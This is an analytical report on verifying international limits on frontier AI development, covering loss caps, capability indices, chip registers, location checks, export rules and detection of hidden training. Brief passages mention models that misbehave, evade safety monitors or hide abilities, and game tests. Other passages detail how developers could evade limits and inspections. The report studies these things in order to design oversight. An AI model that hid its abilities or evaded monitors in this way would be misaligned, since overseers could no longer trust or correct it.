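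Some evidence supports this worry. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. In December, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait, including a misaligned one, more common. But this is an early attempt to explain the effect, and it does not show that extra reinforcement learning is riskier than extra pretraining. Kaplan's third point is plausible but has less support than the first.

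### Gaming and stored-up progress

Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but a limit on capability would give them a reason to want low scores. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe a model trained never to use the letter Z. It could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to some tokens that occur in the test text.

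A less extreme version is enough to evade a limit. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a billion to each of a group of tokens that make up 1% of the test text. Each of those tokens now has a loss of 20.7, which raises the average to 0.90, close to GPT-4's. The model would perform as well as before on everything that did not need those tokens, and the developer could restore them later with a little more training.

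An auditor would probably notice anything this crude. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training algorithms and datasets, and train the model further to bring out abilities that a company has hidden. Some cases would remain unclear even with full access. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once for good technical reasons, and the model might then score worse at predicting the next one. A company can easily report the score, but checking that the company hasn't manipulated it requires the kind of access that a narrow indicator was supposed to avoid.

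Larsen and colleagues' other main objection is that if a limit applied only to finished models, companies would keep looking for better pretraining methods and save them up. A company that broke the rule, or waited until it was relaxed, could then quickly catch up with the original trend. The methods could also reach others through theft or a leak. The three authors concede that almost any slowdown causes a build-up of some kind. A limit on loss causes somewhat less build-up than a limit on all capabilities, because companies could still use improvements made after pretraining.

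They think the proposal would still be better than nothing, as long as a reasonable third party acted as judge. They would like it much more if it also limited research on pretraining algorithms. Other work from the AI Futures Project favours different measures. Dean and Larsen propose a cap on research compute, and *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones.

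### Capability indices

Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The score would come from an index such as Epoch AI's, which combines 37 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The underlying method is the one Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

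expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Analysts estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, so two models do not need to have taken the same tests, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. This is useful for a long-lived agreement, because analysts can drop tests that have become too easy and add harder ones without starting a new scale.

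Analysts still have to make choices that affect the result. In one analysis, Epoch AI first corrected the scores for guessing. By its formula, a model that gets 40% on a test with four options per question, where guesses succeed 25% of the time, has a corrected score of (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20%. Anthropic's version of the index also includes internal benchmarks that outsiders do not have. This may be why it gives o3 a score of 149, just above Epoch AI's 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5. A two-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress at the pace Epoch AI measured. That is harmless in a research chart but could decide whether a model exceeds a legal limit.

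Outsiders cannot calculate a model's score without access to the model. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Epoch AI had no official score for it, and Todd had to use estimates by others. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), METR later charted the scores of some of Anthropic's internal models but was allowed to publish almost none of the underlying data. dprkay redrew the chart with different groups of models and found that a one-off jump followed by a moderate acceleration fitted the points quite well.

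The causes of such trends are also disputed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with its research, but the cause could instead be that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. A regulator who used the index to detect AI accelerating its own development might confuse these two causes.

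### Tests for particular dangers

An index averages over many skills, so a model could stay below an overall limit while being unusually good at, say, breaking into computer systems. Dangerous-capability tests measure such an ability directly. They come closest to what a regulator wants to know, but they are the hardest to standardise.

The result of a capability test depends heavily on how hard the testers try. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, a team that makes 20 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing no success. With 100 attempts, that chance falls below 1%. Better tools, better prompts or further training might raise the success rate itself. Testers also need a version of the model without its safeguards, because a model that refuses a harmful request may still be able to carry it out.

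One successful attack proves that a model has an ability, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers missed a better method. Similarly, IAEA inspectors can prove that a declaration is false by finding undeclared material, but finding none never quite proves that the declaration is complete.

Cotra adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful models might try to undermine human control, and that they can't easily tell whether training has taught a model to game the tests. Kaplan's proposed test of whether models can evade monitors would have this problem, since a model that can evade a monitor might also be able to hide that ability.

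### What an outsider could verify

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published losses, because nobody outside the company has the code it uses as test text or most of the models. Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. A common test text would help, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could produce one fairly easily. Ivanov has already done something similar for open models, using text that appeared after their training data ended. Each test would need fresh text, in case companies kept the old text and trained on it.

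| Measure | Can an outsider reproduce it? | Can two companies' results be compared? | Warning before training ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on a company's private code | No | Only the shape of the trend | Yes, during pretraining |
| Loss on a shared text | With access to the model as it stood after pretraining | Roughly, after correcting for tokenisers | Yes, during pretraining |
| Capability index | With access to the finished model, if all the benchmarks are available | If testers use the same methods | Only by testing unfinished versions |
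| Dangerous-capability tests | With access to a version without safeguards, and expert testers | Only under a common procedure | Only by testing unfinished versions |

Comparing models by their loss on a shared text would still be inexact, because a model scores better on text that resembles its training data. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used benchmarks instead of loss to compare small models trained on datasets from different years, although the results were noisier. They found that better data improved compute efficiency twelvefold between 2019 and 2025, while better model design improved it 3.7-fold. Companies compete largely on data, so differences in training data will probably continue to distort comparisons by loss.

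A verifier might not need the weights to calculate loss, because the company could run the model on the shared text and return the probability of each token. But a company that wanted its model to look less capable could add noise to those probabilities or run a weaker model, much as a reactor operator might replace a fuel assembly with a dummy. For this and the other tests, the verifier would need to establish which model produced the answers.

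Loss gives the earliest warning because researchers can predict it from smaller runs before a large one begins. Kaplan agrees that it is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Forecasting particular abilities takes at least one more uncertain step. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compares six methods. Some predict benchmark scores directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a general capability score. A verifier could use such forecasts to decide when to begin testing, but a limit that took effect only after the final test would come too late to prevent a developer from copying the weights.

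Limits on the model could work for companies that present their models for testing. Kaplan's package would require giving verifiers more access to those companies, because estimating how much AI speeds up research requires information about the research itself. Kaplan suggests placing outside auditors at the companies. None of these tests would reveal a model that a developer had trained in secret, so verifiers would still have to look for the hardware to find one.

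## Counting the chips

Chips are in one respect simpler to verify than models, because they can be counted. A compute inventory, the closest equivalent to nuclear material accountancy, is a list of every AI chip the regime covers, with its owner and location. The verifier updates the list as chips move, and inspectors visit sites to check whether the chips are there.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. A developer can link many sites so that they work as one, and a covert site may be hard to detect, but few companies make the chips. In their approach, the verifier first locates each chip at some starting point, such as the factory, and then keeps it under observation.

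### From the factory to the shredder

The count can begin at the packaging plants, where most of the output is AI hardware. A plant reports how many working chips it finished, and the verifier compares that number with the parts the plant received. Suppose each chip needs six memory stacks. If the plant received 600,000 stacks and reports 95,000 finished chips, it must account for the other 30,000 stacks as stock or scrap. This check would not cover a factory that the verifier does not know about.

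Each chip then needs an identity that is hard to fake. Anyone can copy a printed serial number or move a label from one board to another. A private key, a secret number stored inside the chip, is harder to fake. The verifier sends the chip a random message, the chip uses the key to compute a signature, and the verifier checks the signature against a public record. Nvidia supports such signed reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). For older chips, inspectors would have to rely on labels or on a second processor fitted beside the chip, an option Scher and Thiergart mention.

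A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company before it is used. Each sale should create two records, the seller's and the buyer's, and the register's operator has to follow up any chip that a seller reports sending but no buyer reports receiving. The operator also has to link the serial numbers of chips, boards and servers, because each chip is built into a board and each board into a server. Resales will probably be the weak point. A large cloud company has staff to report a transfer of 50,000 chips, but a small firm selling forty used servers may not know that it has to report the sale.

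The owner also declares where the chip is, ideally down to the rack. Governments may regard the locations of data centres as sensitive. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This gives reason to hope that governments will disclose data centre locations if they do not expect an attack, but Iran's dispute with the IAEA since 2025 suggests that governments that do expect one may not.

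The operator periodically takes a physical inventory, and inspectors check it. A fuel factory has to shut down for this, but a software query can list every chip in a data centre while it is running. The list comes through the operator's own computers, however, so inspectors still have to look at some of the hardware.

The last entry in a chip's record is its retirement, which is easy to abuse because an old chip may still work after it becomes unprofitable to run. A fleet of a million chips that turns over every five years retires 200,000 a year. If one in twenty of those were sold to a dealer instead of shredded, 10,000 working chips would leave the list every year, each plausibly recorded as retired. The verifier would therefore want to watch the destruction or receive the remains.

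### The balance for chips

These records feed an equation with the same form as the one for MUF:

chips unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − transfers − retirements − counted stock

Suppose a cloud company starts the year with 900,000 chips, receives 200,000, transfers 70,000 to other owners and retires 30,000. Its books show 1,000,000. If the count is 999,400, then 600 chips are unaccounted for.

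As with fuel assemblies, the balance should be zero, but in practice it won't be, because a technician may swap a failed board for a spare without logging it, or a shipment may be in a customs warehouse on the day of the count. But an inspector can ask about each of the 600 by its serial number, which nobody can do with 3 kg of plutonium spread through the pipes of a plant.

In other ways, chips are harder to track than nuclear material. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. AI chips give off nothing distinctive when they are switched off, and they are small. Eight hundred of them, installed in a hundred servers, would fit in a handful of lorries. Unlike plutonium, they also have an open resale market.

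Chips already in circulation are a further problem, because no register records where the 20 million or so H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 went. The first declarations under a new regime would therefore be as hard to test for completeness as North Korea's was in 1992. This problem would shrink over time, because new chips quickly outnumber old ones. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone equalled a tenth of everything sold by the end of 2025. A register that began with new production would soon cover a large share of the world's compute, but anyone who wanted to hide a project could still use older, unlisted chips.

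A verifier could not accept even a 99% accurate chip register, because a 1% error leaves room for a violation. In a register of one million chips, that error amounts to 10,000 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 2.9 million chip-days, so 10,000 chips could finish one in about 290 days.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can detect a large shortfall by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose 29,000 of the million listed chips are missing, enough for a 10^26-operation training run in 100 days. A chip chosen at random then has a 97.1% chance of being in place, so the chance that n checks find nothing missing is 0.971^n. This falls just below 5% after 102 checks, which gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet.

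The same arithmetic means inspectors must sample more chips as algorithms improve. If the quantity of concern drops to 800 chips, only 0.08% of the list is missing, and the required sample grows to about 3,700.

Both figures hold only if the list is complete, the inspector chooses at random and each identification is genuine. If the 29,000 chips were never on the list, no sample drawn from it will reveal them. If the operator chooses which servers to open, or knows the choice a week ahead, it can make sure those servers are full. If an old chip with a copied label passes as a new one, the inspector will record the new chip as present.

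The chance of detecting missing chips also depends on how they are clustered. Suppose the million chips are in 10,000 racks of 100. Checking all 200 chips in two racks saves walking, but if the operator has emptied 290 whole racks, it gives only a 6% chance of finding an empty one. Checking one chip in each of 102 racks brings the chance back to 95% with about half as many checks. If the operator has instead taken about three chips from every rack, fully checking any rack will reveal the loss. An inspector who does not know which pattern to expect should spread the checks across many racks.

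Clustering by site is worse because travelling between sites takes more effort than walking around one. If the fleet occupies 20 equal sites and all the missing chips belong to one of them, an inspector who visits two sites has a 10% chance of choosing the right one, however many chips they test at each. The operator could also move chips from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors, as with the borrowed fuel assembly at a reactor.

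The simple calculation leaves out honest mistakes. Suppose poor record-keeping means that 0.1% of listed chips are not where the records say they are. A sample of 3,700 would then turn up about four missing chips at an innocent company and seven at one that had also diverted 800 chips, which is too small a difference to support an accusation. To tell the two apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, inspectors would need to check about 23,000 chips. The table shows the labour each sample would require, assuming each check takes 15 minutes, including opening the server.

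| What inspectors have to detect | Chips to check | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| 29,000 missing, records otherwise perfect | 102 | 3 |
| 800 missing, records otherwise perfect | 3,700 | 117 |
| 800 missing, with 0.1% honest mistakes | 23,000 | 720 |

The last figure is close to the 850 person-days that the IAEA once planned for a medium-sized reprocessing plant. Inspectors could instead trace every gap until they find the chip, which is feasible for seven gaps but slow if the missing chips have passed through several dealers. Either way, how much work inspection takes depends on how accurate the records are, so a regime would gain more from fining sloppy bookkeeping than from hiring a few more inspectors.

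### Checking location from a distance

Between visits, a verifier could ask the chips themselves. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, the chip signs it with its private key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip that should be in Singapore replies to a server there within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. The operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer unless something else can produce the chip's signature. Combining the limits from servers in several places narrows down where the chip can be.

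Voltgrid News reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That corresponds to about a third of a millisecond in optical fibre, so small delays in network equipment matter. The method can show that a chip has not gone from Singapore to China, but it cannot reliably distinguish one data centre from its neighbour, or Singapore from Johor Bahru across the strait in Malaysia. This is accurate enough for a country's total. Scher and Thiergart consider the imprecision an advantage, because a government might accept a system that reveals only a chip's general location.

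An attacker who extracts the chip's key can defeat the location check by putting the key in a cheap computer near the trusted server. That computer will answer promptly while the chip works somewhere else. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal account of Scher and Thiergart's report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that current chips were not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. Smugglers who deal in a few hundred servers may lack the skill to do it, but a government, which is the kind of party that signs a treaty, probably has it.

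Nvidia introduced a commercial tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It estimates chips' locations from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the records in audits, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). Nvidia has not given a starting date or said which chips the requirement covers.

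The tool now monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. So far their owners have installed it voluntarily, which a smuggler would not do. A chip's failure to respond is informative only if the verifier knows that the chip exists and should be responding, so remote checks also require a register of chips.

### Tamper-evident hardware and visits

One answer to key theft is to make it detectable. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure around an AI chip and a guard processor that would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for a lower standard because a determined state can probably open any package given enough time. The hardware should be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can tell afterwards that somebody has interfered. The IAEA relies on its seals in the same way.

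This seems the right standard for an inventory, provided inspectors do inspect the chips in person. A verifier who found a broken enclosure on a chip would learn only that the earlier location reports may be false, and by then the chip may have been used for months of prohibited work.

The hardware is also years away. Ansari repeats an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the more ambitious on-chip mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, that means late 2031 at the earliest. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year until then, the quantity of concern would fall to one or two of today's chips. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but it suggests that waiting for perfect hardware would be a mistake. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design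 and test one kind of guard processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, which would shorten the wait.

Inspectors need no new technology to count chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras, and they could do so almost at once if governments let them in. Baker's rough calculations suggest that for AI development in large data centres, the direct cost of inspection would be lower than or similar to what states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation. The estimate dates from 2023, before chip shipments reached millions per quarter, and it assumes that nobody can do the same work on ordinary consumer chips.

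Nvidia already visits some customers after delivery to confirm that its products are still where they should be, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). A seller knows its products and customers better than any inspector, but it has a conflict of interest because it wants to sell to those customers again.

### Smuggling and the bills in Congress

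Chip smuggling into China gives some idea of how inaccurate the present records can be. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, more than fifteen times the 29,000 in the sampling example. If each matched an H100 and they all worked together, they could finish a 10^26 run in under a week. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, which confirms that the smuggling happens but not how many chips it involves.

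Chips can be smuggled without leaving a gap in the seller's accounts. A company in a third country can legally order servers, take delivery and send them on, and the paperwork will look correct until someone visits the buyer and counts the servers. Ansari argues that American export controls assume an ability to verify who uses a chip after its sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide that ability.

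The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of checking whether an exported AI chip has gone to a forbidden destination. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) describes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Commerce could choose among several methods, including on-site audits and location pings, and the requirement would start within a year of enactment, up from 180 days in an earlier draft. Companies would also have to tell BIS when the method fails to confirm a chip's location or when there is evidence of tampering. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years.

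Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. The objection is sound given how the sampling works, though Commerce could add surprise visits in its regulations. Rehman also points to a clause that would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip. This clause may be the most useful part of the bill for a future treaty because it describes a chip register.

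Companies have argued over whether the tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says they never put this in writing. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to impose location checks on its own customers, which makes his account easier to believe, at least for checks good enough to deter ordinary smugglers.

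As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, had just backed a group of chip bills for the first time. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed to join the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The same package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

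Even if Congress passes all of this, the records would cover only chips that leave the United States, which holds about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. A treaty partner such as China would want to see the inventory of chips that stay in the country.

### The November 2026 rule on remote use

A chip can also serve a forbidden customer without moving. A Chinese company can rent computing time in Malaysia, and an inspector there would still find every chip in its declared rack. On 19 November 2026 the United States brought in a rule that, according to BIS (2026), aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

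According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A later owner that turns the same chips over to such customers also needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January.

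"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform just under 10^25 operations in a year, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The BIS threshold is therefore far below today's quantity of concern, 29,000 chips, but close to the 800 that better algorithms might reduce it to in two years.

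The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report the deliveries, which gives BIS some of the transfer records that an inventory needs. But a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now face a new layer of compliance.

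The threshold is low, but it applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, not to each customer. Forty unconnected data centres could each rent 750 H100s to the same Chinese company, 30,000 chips in total, and all stay below it. If the company then connected them for a single training run, they might count as linked, but BIS would first have to find out about the connection.

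## Checking what declared chips are used for

An inspector who finds every chip in its declared rack still doesn't know whether the chips are serving customers or training a prohibited model. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an operator can switch a chip between them in seconds. But training leaves physical traces. Serving customers only requires running data forwards through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then an update of the weights. Chips that train a model together also have to exchange results after every round, roughly once a second.

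A verifier could look for these traces in four kinds of signal.

| Signal | What it can show | What can disguise it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between chips | Regular bursts as chips exchange updates; the job itself, if someone records the contents | Padding, or mixing training with other traffic | Volumes reveal little, but contents include customers' data and parts of the model |
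| Power draw | The rhythm of training, and a rough limit on total work | Irregular timing, or mixing in inference | Little at the level of a building, much more from a fast sensor beside the chip |
| Memory use | Whether a chip holds the extra data that training needs | Filling memory in advance, or training only a few weights | Roughly the size of the model, unless the verifier reads the contents |
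| Chip telemetry (a chip's readings about itself) | How busy, hot and full the chip is, second by second | The same tricks, plus false readings | No code, weights or training data |

Fast sensors on a power cable could reveal sensitive information, even though the cable looks harmless. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) notes that researchers have used physical emissions to recover the design and weights of neural networks. A verifier who wants a more detailed signal may therefore have to ask the operator to accept a greater risk of exposing this information.

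### Recognising training by its traces

Nvidia chips report nine basic readings, such as power, temperature and memory in use, and software can collect them every second without slowing the job. Rahman and Tajdari (2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*) collected these readings during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and used them to teach a classifier to separate training from other work. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, missing about 1% of training and wrongly flagging about 3% of everything else.

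That would still produce mostly false alarms in a large fleet. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 chips are secretly being used for training and the classifier checks each chip once. It would flag 989 of the 1,000, but also about 3,000 of the other 99,000, so three in four alarms would be false. Checking again would help only if the errors were random, and an unusual but innocent job would probably be flagged every time.

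Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training workloads and retrained the classifier to detect them. On the hardest workloads, its accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%. The most successful disguise mixed ordinary inference with low-rank adaptation, which updates only a small set of added weights. The training workloads were mainly supervised training and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, would probably be harder to recognise.

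Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator who controls the software can forge the readings or replay old ones. They instead clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier was 97% accurate on models left out of its training data. They then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%, and tested each with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifiers detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth, again diluted low-rank adaptation. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the weights change raised that figure to at least 98%.

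Both classifiers needed examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the declared work and raised an alarm at anything that looked different. In a day of testing, this caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to establish a rate. The test also used only one chip and one very small model.

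The approach depends on a reference recording free of hidden training. Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. Detection of one kind of hidden training, which shared the chip with inference, fell from 100% to zero, and no alarm revealed the problem. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later test the monitor with training they run themselves. The test training has to resemble what an operator might hide, because the corrupted monitor still caught undisguised training.

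### What a power meter can measure

A meter on a building's electricity supply measures the combined power use of thousands of chips, but the rhythm of a large training run still shows because the chips work in step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

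The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each round, hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the software still caught 87% of the runs disguised this way. In a small real training experiment, the same disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result, so an operator would need nearly twice as many chips or nearly twice as much time. The main doubt is whether real buildings behave like the simulation. Equipment that strongly suppressed power swings at the training rhythm roughly halved the detection rate, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

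Every operation costs energy, so a meter might also limit how much work an operator could hide, whatever its kind. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, estimated this limit from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. A declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the numbers the chip was multiplying. An operator could run the declared work on cheap numbers, let the verifier assume expensive ones, and spend the difference of 1.09 picojoules on about two hidden operations at 0.51 each. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power leaves room for a little more. The worst case occurs when declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity:

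hidden work = 0.42 × (1.09 ÷ 0.51) + 0.26 = 1.16

Hidden work is measured as a share of the chip's maximum output in the declared number format, so it could exceed 100% by using a faster format. The bound assumes that every condition favors the cheater at once, but in an actual test the researchers hid 41% of a chip's capacity.

Re-running the declared work to measure its true energy use lowers the bound to 0.34, and adding every other restriction in the paper lowers it to 0.059. But re-running helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and nobody yet has a deployable way to check that. Even 0.059 is about as large as the error Dean and Larsen expect in audited compute reports. In a large fleet, that is too high to exclude a single hidden run, so power meters seem better at detecting training than at ruling it out.

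### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six largely independent layers of verification. The proposal draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chip logs its own activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
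| Network taps | Devices intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters estimate total work, and a secure cluster re-runs declared jobs to see whether they add up to it | Needs trusted clusters and unfinished technology |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
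| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | Other states find it hard to check |

The scheme covers uses of thousands of chips over several months. That would include a run of 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 chips today. After two years of better algorithms, 800 chips might be enough, and the scheme would not cover a run that small.

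A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance alone, with the others as backups if it failed. If each layer had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, the six together would have a 98% chance. But some layers share weaknesses. Network taps and analogue sensors both rely on secure clusters to analyse the evidence, so a flaw in those clusters would weaken both. Baker and colleagues think states could, with little preparation, use the three layers that rely on people, but expect operators to be able to get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

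### Commit, sample, re-run

The technical layers become much stronger if the verifier can repeat some of the declared work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how two rival governments might do this without trusting each other's computers. The method relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that software computes from data. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct a long document from its hash. An operator can therefore commit to a record without showing it by handing over its hash.

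1. A network tap on the cable between a group of servers and the outside world copies everything that passes. It computes hashes of the data and sends only those to the verifier.
2. The operator receives the same hashes and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the traffic and can add a list matching hashes to jobs, such as answering a particular customer's request.
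4. Days or months later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre.
5. Those computers hash the data again. If data are missing or a hash does not match, the operator has failed the check.
6. If the hashes match, the computers re-run the job from its recorded inputs and compare the result with the recorded output. They also check whether the job was permitted, then release a minimal verdict.

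Like an IAEA seal, the hash lets the operator keep the evidence, and the verifier will detect any alteration when it checks that record.

As in a chip count, sampling limits the verifier's work because the number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on the total number of records. If an operator falsifies 1% of the records, the chance that 300 random checks find no false ones is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of exposing the operator. If the operator falsifies 0.1%, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

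In a fleet the size of Anthropic's, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP spread over a year would use about 0.67% of the chips' time. If each record represented the same amount of chip time, checking about 450 records at random would give a 95% chance of finding part of the run. If the operator did the run in a month, it would use 8% of that month's chip time, and 36 checks would be enough. If better algorithms made the run 36 times smaller, as two years of sixfold annual gains would, and the operator spread it over a year, about 16,000 checks would be needed.

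*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, running continuously, could re-run enough samples for strong statistical assurance, regardless of the operator's size. The estimate assumes that hidden work makes some of the records false, but an operator may be able to hide work while keeping its records accurate.

### Spare capacity and duplicated work

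The verifier also has to check that the declared work would have kept all the declared chips busy. Otherwise, an operator that can produce all its declared output with 60 of its 100 chips could declare that all 100 were busy and use the other 40 to train something else. Every sample of the declared work would still re-run correctly. An exact re-run of a job shows how the original hardware carried it out, and Cankaya suggests using this to estimate how much of the chips' time and memory the declared jobs needed.

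An operator could fill the gap by declaring the same job twice or repeating calculations needlessly. Cankaya proposes collecting evidence that identifies each pass through a model and ties it to particular hardware at a particular time, so that a copied record would stand out. Some repetition is innocent, because training software often recalculates intermediate results to save memory. A verifier who counted only the operations the algorithm strictly requires would wrongly conclude that the chips had time to spare.

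*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal overview of the field, sets out three targets, at least one of which verification would have to reach to slow training substantially:

- account for more than 95% of all computation;
- wipe the chips' memory every few minutes;
- leave less than 0.01% of the capacity of the outputs available for hidden messages.

Its author knew of no prototype that reached any of them. Slowing training is also a more modest aim than preventing even a single run, since an unexplained 5% of a large fleet would still be enough for several runs.

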